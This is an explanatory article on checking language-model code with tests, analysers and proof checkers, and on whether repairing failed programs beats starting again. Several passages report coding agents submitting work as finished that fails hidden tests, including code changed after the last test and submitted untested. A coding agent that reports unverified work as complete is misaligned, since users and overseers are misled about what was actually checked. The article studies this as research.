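# Pairing language models with verifiers to correct errors in code

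## How models go wrong about code, and how a verifier can catch them

Language models such as GPT and Claude now write a large share of new software, and some of that code is wrong. A model's incorrect programs usually look as plausible as its correct ones, and the model often can't distinguish them. One remedy is to connect the model to a second program that tests the code, analyses it or checks a proof about it, and to have the model revise the code until it passes. Programmers have used such tools on human-written code for decades, but it is newer to use them on code from a language model, which can easily make another attempt.

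### One function, five tools

The function below, in the language C, should count down from x to zero in steps of two and then return.

```c
void countdown(unsigned int x) {
    while (x != 0) {
        x = x - 2;
    }
}
```

It looks fine: x can't be negative, and it gets smaller on every pass. But start it at 7 and it goes 5, 3, 1, and then it has to compute 1 − 2. An unsigned integer can't hold −1, so C wraps the result around to the largest value the type can hold, which is 4,294,967,295 on most machines. That number is odd as well. Subtracting 2 never turns an odd number into an even one, the wrap adds 2³², which is even, and zero is even. So the loop runs forever for every odd x and ends properly for every even one. (The C standard lets an optimising compiler assume that a loop like this ends, and delete it. Take the code as written.)

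Suppose the function must return for every x. A test runs it on an input that somebody picked. The function returns on 10, so that test passes, but on 7 it hangs until the test times out and fails. The function would always pass a test suite containing only 2, 10 and 100.

A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs itself. Half of all integers are odd, so it would hit a hang almost at once and report the input that caused it. A fuzzer with a tight time limit would also wrongly report a hang for 4,000,000,000, because the loop needs two billion passes before the function returns.

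A static analyser checks code for particular kinds of mistake without running it. One that looks for memory errors would report nothing, since the function has no pointers or arrays. One that looks for arithmetic overflow might flag the right line, `x - 2`, but wouldn't warn that the loop can run forever.

A program verifier such as Dafny tries to prove the requirement for all inputs at once, though someone would first have to rewrite the function in Dafny's language. To prove that a loop ends, it needs a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't shrink forever. The obvious candidate is x, but the proof fails because x grows on the pass where it starts at 1. If the programmer adds the condition that x starts out even, and a loop invariant (a statement that holds before and after every pass) that x stays even, the proof succeeds because an even number other than zero is at least 2, so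 the subtraction never wraps.

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq leaves most of the proving to a person or a model and checks each step. It would reject any attempted proof that the function returns for every x, because that statement is false, but it would accept a proof that the function never returns for odd x. The argument above about odd and even numbers is roughly that proof.

The countdown is a shortened version of an example from Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*. They gave 14 models 500 C programs from a competition for verification tools and asked, for each, whether a stated property held. In this example, Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, identified the wrap-around but still concluded that x must eventually reach zero. Every model confirmed at least 84% of the properties that did hold,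 but four of the 14 found fewer than half of the faults. The best at finding faults, Claude Opus 4.7, found 92% overall but only 77.7% in programs of 101 to 200 lines, which isn't long for a program. The models answered without first reasoning step by step. Such reasoning might have helped, but it didn't when the team switched it on for one small model and changed nothing else.

Bayer and colleagues also had a model sort the 1,069 faults that the 14 had missed. In 44% of cases, the model that missed the fault had overlooked the edge case that triggers it, as with the odd numbers here. In 27% it had found the bug and then explained it away, and in 19% it had made a plain reasoning error. Some mistakes are cruder. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark in which models write code and specifications in Lean, includes a program by OpenAI's o4-mini that calls `Int.xor`, a method that doesn't exist in Lean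 4. A compiler catches such mistakes immediately, but edge cases are harder to catch and are the main reason to use a stronger verifier.

### What a verifier guarantees

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, like "returns for every x". A verifier is any program outside the model that accepts or rejects the model's output, so all five tools above count. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word more narrowly, for checkers that come with a guarantee, and calls the rest judges. The broad sense suits code better because much of the checking in practice is just running tests.

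A verifier can accept a wrong program (a false accept), as the suite with only even inputs does, or reject a correct one (a false reject), as the fuzzer would if a corrected but slow countdown ran past its time limit. A sound verifier never accepts a program that breaks the stated specification, so it has no false accepts. But no tool can decide for every possible program whether it ends, so a sound tool has to reject some correct programs or run forever on them. Program verifiers often reject correct code because they can't find a proof, and then someone has to supply a better invariant.

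Soundness also guarantees less than the name suggests. Without its loop, the countdown function does nothing but still returns for every x, so a sound verifier has to accept it. If the user wanted an actual countdown, the specification is at fault because it requires too little, and a more rigorous checker can't fix that.

### The loop, and three uses for a verdict

Nearly every system that pairs a model with a verifier runs some version of this loop:

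1. The model receives the task and proposes a program.
2. The verifier checks the program.
3. If the verifier rejects it, the system returns either the bare verdict or a counterexample, such as "x = 7 did not return within one second".
4. The model revises the program with that information in its prompt, or starts again without seeing the failed attempt. (Which of the two works better for the same money is a matter of dispute.)
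5. The loop stops when the verifier accepts, or when the budget of attempts runs out.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, describes this in the terms of the philosopher Karl Popper, with the program as a conjecture and the failed test as a refutation. This description is fair as long as the refutation is genuine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a check that runs against the wrong version of a program, so the model tries to repair code that never ran. It also warns against experiments that feed hidden test results back to the model. If the deployed system won't have those results, the experiment doesn't measure how well that system will perform.

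A little arithmetic shows why the verifier's errors matter so much. Suppose each proposal is right with probability p, and the verifier falsely accepts a share a of wrong programs and falsely rejects a share r of right ones. If the rounds are independent, the chance that an accepted program is right is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a].

With a sound verifier, a is zero and the expression equals 1 however bad the model is. A bad model may need more attempts or never produce a correct program, but any program the verifier accepts is still correct. If a is above zero, a weak model can get many wrong programs accepted because it submits so many.

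The verdict has three uses. The system can use it as a filter, having the model write twenty programs and keeping one that passes. It can also use it as feedback, putting the counterexample into the next prompt. Finally, developers can use it as a training signal, fine-tuning the model on accepted programs or rewarding it for each acceptance. Chen and colleagues note that the same score can rank candidates and later train the model, and that several systems do both. Developers can also train a model on the text a checking tool outputs. Bayer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,208 records of bugs from an analysis tool, and with step-by-step reasoning switched on, the share of faults it found rose from 49.4% to 67.3%. False accepts probably do the most harm in training, because they teach the model to write more bad programs instead of just letting one through.

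### Asking the model to check itself

A simpler approach than any of these is to ask the model to check its own answer. Complexity theory seems to support this, because for many problems checking a solution is far easier than finding one. Several papers published in 2023 reported good results from having a model repeatedly criticise and revise its own work.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, looked at where those gains came from. In two of the methods, the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Such a loop can raise accuracy but not lower it, because it never revises a right answer. The team then had models review and revise their answers without using the correct ones to decide when to stop. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and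 to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on a multiple-choice test of common sense. The GPT-4 figures rest on samples of 200 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little, but all four models lost accuracy on both benchmarks. GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its maths answers, and when it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

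*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tests GPT-4 on puzzles that a short program can check with certainty. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours a network so that no two neighbours match. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names scrambled. GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each in three ways: with a single answer, in a loop where it checked its own answers, and in a loop of up to 15 rounds where a sound checker replied only that the answer was wrong. Separate runs measured GPT-4's error rates as a checker.

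| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 as checker | Sound checker | GPT-4's false accepts | GPT-4's false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring it produced and went on to produce worse ones. With those rates, the formula above gives an accepted colouring about an 11% chance of being right, lower than the 16% for a single answer. For Blocksworld the formula gives about 75%, and self-checking did help there. The formula is only a rough approximation because the rounds aren't really independent, and it predicts a gain for Game of 24, where GPT-4 lost two points.

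Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the error rather than fixing it. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) cites work by Tyen and colleagues in which models often failed to find mistakes that they could correct once shown where they were. If that holds for code, a verifier can help by finding errors that the model misses. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, using the model's own uncertainty to trigger corrections lowered the pass rate by 3.2 to 9.7 points in every configuration. Correction based on the results of running tests was the only method that raised the pass rate in every configuration where the team tried it.

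### LLM-Modulo

Building on their puzzle experiments, the Arizona State University group proposed a design in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). In this design, a language model generates guesses and outside critics check them. Hard critics, such as a plan checker, a simulator or a set of unit tests, check correctness. Soft critics check things like style, and may themselves be language models. A controller combines their feedback into the next prompt, which may include only "no, try again", one error, all the errors, or a suggested fix. The system releases a plan only when every hard critic has passed it.

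Soundness comes entirely from the hard critics, while completeness, meaning whether the system finds a solution at all, depends on whether the model ever guesses one. With a plan checker in the loop, the model reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds and 70% on a logistics task, but only about 10% on a scrambled version of Blocksworld, where it rarely produced a plausible guess. People help write the critics' models and specify what the user wants, but they are deliberately kept out of the inner loop, because a person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be steering the model to it without noticing.

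Kambhampati and colleagues concede that existing planning software solves such puzzles far more efficiently, but reply that a model can make guesses in domains that no planner covers. They add in a footnote that automated programming has stuck to this approach because it has no ready-made solver. Code is therefore a better case for their proposal than planning was.

The paper also argues that language models cannot plan or verify by themselves, noting that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. The design doesn't depend on a claim that strong, because a sound critic is useful whenever the model is sometimes wrong and can't reliably tell when. The field has moved in the same direction. Chen and colleagues found that almost every new system of this kind in their survey bases its criticism on an outside signal, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

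### The Venice study

*Helping LLMs improve code generation using feedback from testing and static analysis* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and repair on the same programs, which makes the gap between them easy to see. The researchers took 100 beginner-level tasks from MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and adapted them to C. Four open models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Mixtral 8x7B) wrote the programs. All four produced code that compiled for 89 of the tasks, which gave 356 programs. Of these, 201 passed their unit tests, with pass rates from 46% for Gemma to 65% for Llama 3 70B. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, reported 44 possible safety faults in 28 programs, and the researchers judged five of the reports to be false alarms.

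Each model then answered yes or no to whether a program solved the task. Gemma answered yes almost every time and Llama 8B answered no almost every time. Llama 70B did best, with 64% to 67% accuracy depending on whose code it was judging. Always answering yes would have scored 56%, the share of programs that were correct. Of 25 safety faults, Llama 70B found 5 and Llama 8B found 1. Gemma found 23, but only because it flagged nearly everything.

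The repair phase went much better. The system showed the model a program and one failed test at a time, for up to six rounds. Llama 70B fixed 92 of the 155 programs that had failed (59%), while Llama 8B fixed 41%, Mixtral 33% and Gemma 13%. With Infer's reports in the prompt, Llama 70B and Mixtral each cleared 39 of the 44 reported faults. Across all four models, 39 reports remained at the end, and all but one were false alarms.

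So Llama 70B could remove most of the faults it had failed to detect, though the count may be too high. The same tests were used to guide a repair and to check it, and there were at most three per task. Dolcetti and colleagues describe models that kept adding special cases without reaching a general fix, and with so few tests, a program patched this way could pass. For safety faults, a repair counted as successful once Infer stopped reporting the problem. Infer is neither sound nor complete, so the absence of a report is weaker evidence than a proof.

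### What newer models change

The Venice pass rates are a poor guide to current models, which write much better code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, lists MBPP and HumanEval among the saturated benchmarks and reports that the best system scores 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

Models have improved much less at judging finished code than at writing it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent coding agents (models that can edit files and run programs), including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents completed 95% of requests that came one at a time, but they were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs, while the three GPT models rejected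 41% to 58% of the right ones.

The 53% score is well below the 92% that Claude Opus 4.7 scored on faults in short C programs, but the two tests use different faults. The wrong programs in the 53% test came from runs in which an agent had already submitted its work as finished, so it had probably removed any mistakes it could easily see. The 53% is best read as a score on the errors that remain. It is the more useful of the two numbers because those are the errors a verifier has to catch.

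The models also don't err consistently in one direction. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 26% of correct HumanEval solutions when it judged them without running any code, and up to 36% when the prompt asked for more elaborate answers. On large projects, Claude models accept too much, so correcting for that tendency would have been the wrong adjustment on HumanEval.

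Agents write and run their own tests, but Cuadron and Gupta found that these tests barely lowered the chance of a missed mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) investigated why by examining 249 failed submissions from six models writing engineering simulations. In 55% of the submissions, the agent had both tried too few cases and relied on checks too general to show that the numbers were right. In 15, the agent had changed the code after its last test and submitted it without testing it again.

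Even a little outside information helps these models. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed 51% of the chains without feedback, and 59% when they received a single message after each failed request, stating only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. Depending on the model, agents repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests at the next step without the message, and 28% to 60% with it. But the message also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked before.

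## Repairing a failed program compared with starting again

The simplest system of this kind needs only a model and a test suite. If a program fails the tests, the system can show the model the program and the error message and ask for a corrected version, which researchers call self-repair. Alternatively, it can discard the program and give the model the original task again, which is called resampling. Self-repair resembles how human programmers work, and it nearly always beats a single attempt. Resampling also beats a single attempt, because models generate text partly at random and the next program may be correct. Researchers therefore have to compare self-repair with resampling to find out whether the feedback helps.

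### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 0.2 probability of success, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A system could therefore more than triple its success rate on such a problem without using any error messages. Benchmarks report the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over their problems, as pass@k.

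The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that solves 20% of a benchmark on its first attempt doesn't have a 20% chance on every problem. If half the problems have p = 0.4 and the model can never solve the rest, the average is still 20%, but five attempts solve only 46% of the benchmark. The problems left after a failure are also harder on average than the full set. Here the first attempt misses 80% of the problems, and a fresh attempt would solve only 15% of those. A repair rate of 17% would therefore beat starting again, even though it is below the original 20%. A fair comparison has to test repairs and fresh attempts on the same problems after the same failures.

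A fair comparison also has to count the compute each method uses. A repair prompt contains the failed program and the error message, and the model often writes an explanation before the new code. If a repair therefore uses twice as much compute as a fresh attempt, it should be compared with two fresh attempts. In the example, two fresh attempts would solve 24% of the missed problems, so a repair rate of 17% would be worse. Chen and colleagues also warn that a second attempt may pass only because it fixed the format of the answer.

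### The 2023 comparison

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with resampling at equal budgets for Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using HumanEval and APPS, a harder set of Python problems. A code model wrote a program, and the team ran tests on it. If it failed, a feedback model explained why in words, and the code model wrote a new version with that explanation in its prompt. One model usually did both jobs, but separating them let the team substitute better explanations without changing anything else. The team counted every program, initial or repaired, toward the budget and compared the pass rate with that of the same number of independent programs. Counting tokens instead gave the same trends.

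On 300 APPS problems, GPT-4's pass rate was at most 8% higher, in relative terms, with repair than with resampling. For Code Llama and GPT-3.5, repair mostly did no better than resampling, although it raised GPT-3.5's pass rate by up to 34% on the competition-level problems. GPT-4 did better with more initial programs and fewer repairs of each. When it wrote ten programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, the ratio fell to 0.97. Olausson and colleagues' explanation is that a larger first batch is more likely to include a program that is nearly right.

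Better explanations helped much more. When a stronger model explained the failures, the weaker model beat both its own self-repair and resampling at every budget, though the budgets didn't account for the stronger model's higher price. The researchers also had 16 people explain 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. On competition-level problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Only the human participants ever said they were unsure. GPT-4's ability to repair code in 2023 was therefore limited mainly by its diagnoses, which fits the earlier finding that models can often fix an error once shown where it is.

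### Placebos for feedback

A repair prompt includes the failed program, a statement that it failed, and details from the test. Two studies from 2026 separate the effects of these using placebo prompts, which resemble feedback but contain no useful information.

İşcan tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. Each of the 290 hard cases paired a model with a task for which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each method then had four more attempts per case, and a successful program had to pass a set of hidden tests as well. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. When the prompt included the failed program but no details of the failure, the models solved 18 fewer. When it also included facts from the failed test, they also solved 26. Replacing those facts with generic bullet points in the same layout led to 15 fewer successes.

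So the facts helped, but only enough to cancel the harm from showing the failed program. Even that is uncertain, because generic bullets did better than real facts in a small separate sample. The tie at 26 also slightly overstates how well repair did, since İşcan gave each method the same number of programs and didn't count repair's longer prompts.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder at three sizes, using 378 Python tasks. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

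- a fresh attempt at the original task
- the failed program with a bare notice that it was wrong
- the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value
- the same test output, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting

The table gives the share of tasks solved after eight retries, with thousands of output tokens in brackets.

| Model size | First attempt only | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | With test output | With written diagnosis |
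|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% (63) | 68.8% (90) | 68.8% (129) | 68.8% (345) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% (76) | 70.9% (89) | 73.5% (84) | 74.3% (284) |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% (49) | 80.2% (59) | 81.0% (55) | 82.8% (122) |

With the smallest model, repair using test output scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than fresh attempts, while using twice as many tokens as the fresh attempts. The test output added between 0 and 2.6 points over the bare notice, and none of those differences was statistically significant. This is a little surprising, because the output quoted inputs from the tests used for scoring, which should have favoured repair. At 7 billion parameters, repair with the written diagnosis scored slightly higher than fresh attempts, but the difference was within the noise and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

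In every condition, about half of the gain that eight retries could bring had arrived by the second.

### Anchoring on the failed attempt

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it, when the task may need a different approach. In the repair conditions, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Asking the model to write a diagnosis before retrying reduced this copying by roughly a third and gave the best or joint-best result of the three repair conditions at every size.

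To check whether longer prompts distract a small model whatever they contain, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks, which made no measurable difference. Compression of the model's weights does not appear to explain the loss either, because the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost exactly as much with uncompressed weights. DeepSeek-Coder showed the effect as well as Qwen, losing 13.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters and 4.5 points at 6.7 billion when given the bare notice and failed program.

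Across the six configurations, the penalty shrinks as the first-attempt pass rate rises, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma interprets this as stronger models copying about as much but having better failed programs to copy from. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because a model that solves most tasks on the first attempt has fewer left on which to lose points. Measured as a share of the tasks that failed at first, the penalty is between 14% and 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The penalty still shrinks by this measure, but the evidence for that comes from only two models.

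### Separating the error message from the failed attempt

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied the same question on mathematical proofs in Lean. Lean's checker never accepts a wrong proof of the stated theorem, so weak tests can't distort the result. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs. For each of 167 difficult problems (137 for DeepSeek-Prover), they chose one failed proof and had the model write four new proofs from each version of the prompt. Every version in the table includes an instruction to produce a correct proof.

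| What the prompt added | Problems Qwen solved, of 167 | Problems DeepSeek-Prover solved, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice and its compiler error | 41 | 30 |
| Notice, failed proof and its compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and an error from another problem | 26 | 16 |
| Notice and another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |

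Including the failed proof in the prompt clearly hurt both models. Exact copies of it made up 17% of Qwen's new proofs and 61% of DeepSeek-Prover's. A failed proof of another theorem did not cause similar harm, so the harm comes from the model's own attempt at the same problem rather than from proof-like text in general.

For Qwen, the compiler error undid the damage. An error from another problem undid much less of it, so the model was using the message's content. But most of the recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof was in Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. The error raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on those problems and from 10 to 15 on the other 117, where the gain could be chance. When the failed proof wasn't in the prompt, the correct error helped about as much as one from another problem (41 solved against 39). Compiler errors did not help DeepSeek-Prover,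 possibly because many of them concerned library names that had changed since its training.

This may explain why Verma found no value in test output and İşcan found some. A message can help a model that is stuck on its failed attempt, but how much it helps depends on the message and the model. No repair condition in the three studies showed a reliable advantage over fresh attempts.

Li and Li also tested longer repair loops, in which failed proofs and errors accumulated in the prompt for up to 64 attempts. They used only 11 problems per model and ran the loop ten times on each. Qwen's repair runs succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 62.8% for fresh attempts, though the margin of error is wide enough that repair could be slightly better. DeepSeek-Prover's repair runs succeeded 24.5% of the time, compared with 75.3% for fresh attempts.

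Those figures allow each method the same number of attempts, which favours repair because its attempts use far more input. Qwen's repair attempts averaged about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for fresh ones. When every run was limited to 200,000 tokens in total, repair trailed by 26 points for Qwen and 74 for DeepSeek-Prover. Counting only the tokens the model generates is most favourable to repair, and with a limit of 20,000 of those, Qwen's repair loop matched fresh attempts. Li and Li advise dropping the failed proof, but it is still unclear whether to keep the error message.

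### Do stronger models use feedback better?

Programmers now use much stronger models than these. Nobody appears to have repeated the placebo experiments on the frontier models of 2026, or to have compared repair after a failed test with resampling on those models, using equal compute. The small-model results may not apply to them, because poor diagnosis was the bottleneck in 2023 and newer models should diagnose better. The penalty Verma found had also nearly disappeared in models with 7 billion parameters.

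The most direct evidence comes from Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, which compares up to five attempts with repair against five independent programs on HumanEval:

| Model | Repair | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

As expected, resampling was ahead only for the smallest model. But repair's two leads were small, at six and four of HumanEval's 164 problems. The methods also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Repair ran at zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time, and resampling ran at 0.8.

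Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. The comparison favors repair, because repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while resampling drew five programs for every problem, even when the first one passed. For Llama 3.3 70B, the published figures imply about 475 tokens per program for repair and 280 for resampling. If resampling had also stopped once a program passed, it would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

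Arimbur tested a prompt that asked the model to reason about the error before fixing it. Over two rounds of repair, this raised Llama 70B's gain from 6.7 to 12.2 points, but the 8-billion-parameter model's only from 9.8 to 11.6. Reasoning first seems to help the stronger model make more use of the same error message, although its first-attempt score varied by three points between runs.

Repair success also depends on the type of error. Together, the seven models in the study repaired about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, compared with about 45% of failures where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. An undefined name shows what to fix, while the cause of a wrong answer can be anywhere in the program. As models improve, they should make fewer easy mistakes, so the remaining failures may be harder to repair even as the models get better at repair.

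*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired most programs when the feedback came from tests, though simple feedback was competitive. Comparing kinds of feedback can't show whether starting again would have worked as well.

The closest result to an equal-cost comparison on frontier models concerns proofs. Li and Li cite work by Requena and colleagues in which refining a proof step by step beat repeated single attempts, both in the number of attempts and in cost. Besides giving the model its last failure, that system searched a library of known results and managed what stayed in the prompt. The result suggests that a good repair system can outperform repeated attempts with a strong model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the feedback.

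The advantage of repair over starting again is also uncertain for models of any strength. Olausson and colleagues found that when a problem is easier for a model, its repairs succeed more often, but so do its fresh attempts. A better model improves both methods, and it isn't obvious which improves faster.

### Coding agents

Starting again takes more computation for a coding agent, which may read dozens of files and run several commands before it edits anything. A fresh run has to repeat that work.

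Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, estimated the effect of restarting from 147,002 recorded runs of open-weight models on issues from real software projects. They simulated a system that stops the less promising half of runs after 20,000 tokens and restarts them from scratch, with 75,000 tokens in total per issue. In all four combinations of model and agent software, the system would have solved more issues by letting every run continue. Qwen3-Coder would have solved 46.2% of issues without restarts and 41.5% with them. In one of its two set-ups, Qwen3.5 would have solved 28.7% without restarts and 20.7% with them.

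A replacement run had only 55,000 tokens left, and the predictor that chose which runs to stop did no better than chance at telling a successful run from a failed one on the same issue after 20,000 tokens. As in the earlier example, the model solved many issues either nearly every time or almost never, which limits how much any retry can add. The study doesn't settle whether repair is better than starting again, though, because the runs it stopped were still in progress and no verifier had rejected their work.

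*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise between repairing and restarting. A small monitoring model stops a run that looks likely to fail, and a new run begins without the old conversation. The new run can inspect and apply the old edits, but none are applied at the start, and the prompt describes them as unverified. The team chose this design after noticing that written summaries of the failed run anchored the new one. On a test set of 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% in ordinary runs, 66.8% with restarts from scratch and 71.8% with restarts that could use the old edits.

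Much of the benefit came from false alarms, where the stopped run would have succeeded if left alone. Restarting these runs from scratch failed 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the agent could recover its edits. But restarts with the old edits used 43.8% more tokens than ordinary runs, while restarts from scratch used 18.2% more, so the extra tokens may explain some of the five-point difference.

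Frontier agents show something like anchoring. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected projects where an agent had submitted its work as complete but the work failed hidden tests. They gave five frontier agents the original request, starting either from the failed work or from the clean project, with the same limits on each run. On 90 programming tasks, GPT-6-Sol solved 65.6% from the clean project and 33.5% from the failed work. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0%, and the other three agents also did worse from the failed work.

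The failed work was usually very close to correct, with the median project already passing 98.4% of its hidden tests. Even so, when an agent failed from this starting point, it left exactly the same tests failing in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the agent. When they started from the clean project, the same agents passed most of those tests. Every agent inspected the inherited changes and could have discarded them and started over, but none did in any run.

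This differs from self-repair because the failed work came from another agent, and the new agent got no sign that anything was wrong with it. The missing signal could matter a lot, since the bare failure message in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment made agents much more likely to repair newly failing tests. But noticing the fault isn't always enough. In 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to fix it but still failed, while three of the other agents identified the defect and tried to fix it in at most 2 of 30 each. To compare repair with starting again for a frontier model, someone could give GPT-6-Sol the same failed projects with the output of the failing tests, and see whether it matches the 65.6% it reached from a clean start.

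## Choosing and steering programs by tests

Making many attempts helps only if the system can identify which attempt worked. The benchmarks in the last section came with tests, but most programming requests don't. The model can write the tests too, though they may contain as many mistakes as its programs.

Choosing well among a model's programs can greatly increase the number of problems it solves. In 2022, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47.0% of HumanEval problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 programs per problem, at least one was correct for 92.1% of them.

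### CodeT

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, chose among those 100 programs using only tests that the same model had written. The method has five steps:

1. The model writes many programs for the problem.
2. The model gets the problem again with an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word `assert`. It continues with test cases, each of which pairs an input with an expected output.
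3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the group with the highest score.

The team illustrated the scoring with three programs and five tests for a function that squares a number. These programs and tests fit the pattern of their example:

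| Test | `x * x` | `x ** 2` | `x + x` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `square(3) == 9` | pass | pass | fail |
| `square(0) == 0` | pass | pass | pass |
| `square(2) == 4` | pass | pass | pass |
| `square(1) == 2` | fail | fail | pass |
| `square(3) == 6` | fail | fail | pass |

The last two tests are wrong. The doubling program passes four tests and the two squaring programs each pass three, so choosing by the number of tests passed would select the wrong program. Multiplying that number by the number of programs in the group gives the squaring programs a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and the doubling program a score of 1 × 4 = 4.

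This works only if wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways. If the model had written the doubling program twice, that group would have scored 8 and won. A model that misreads a problem could easily make the same mistake in several programs and in its tests.

On HumanEval, CodeT raised code-davinci-002's score from 47.0% to 65.8%, about two fifths of the way to 92.1%. An older method, which picks the largest group of programs with the same outputs and ignores the expected answers, reached 55.1%. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, CodeT raised the score only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

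Researchers still compare new methods with CodeT. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) gives it up to 500 generated tests per problem on an extended HumanEval, but only 100 on a benchmark with longer problems, where generating tests takes more compute. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's idea to the tests, discarding bad ones based on their agreement with a set of programs.

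### What a leaky test suite lets through

If the tests never reject a right program, the first section's formula for the chance that an accepted program is right shortens to

p / [p + (1 − p)a].

Again, p is the share of the model's programs that are right, and a is the share of wrong ones that pass. The number of programs doesn't appear in the formula, so writing more of them doesn't raise the result.

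With a = 0.1, the tests reject nine out of ten wrong programs. If 30% of the model's programs are right, 81% of the accepted ones are right. If only 5% are right, the figure drops to 34%, because 1,000 programs would include 50 right ones and 95 wrong ones that pass.

The next table shows what happens in the 5% case if the system stops at the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed | Returns a right program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
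|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 27% | 52% | 21% |
| 50 | 34% | 65% | under 0.1% |

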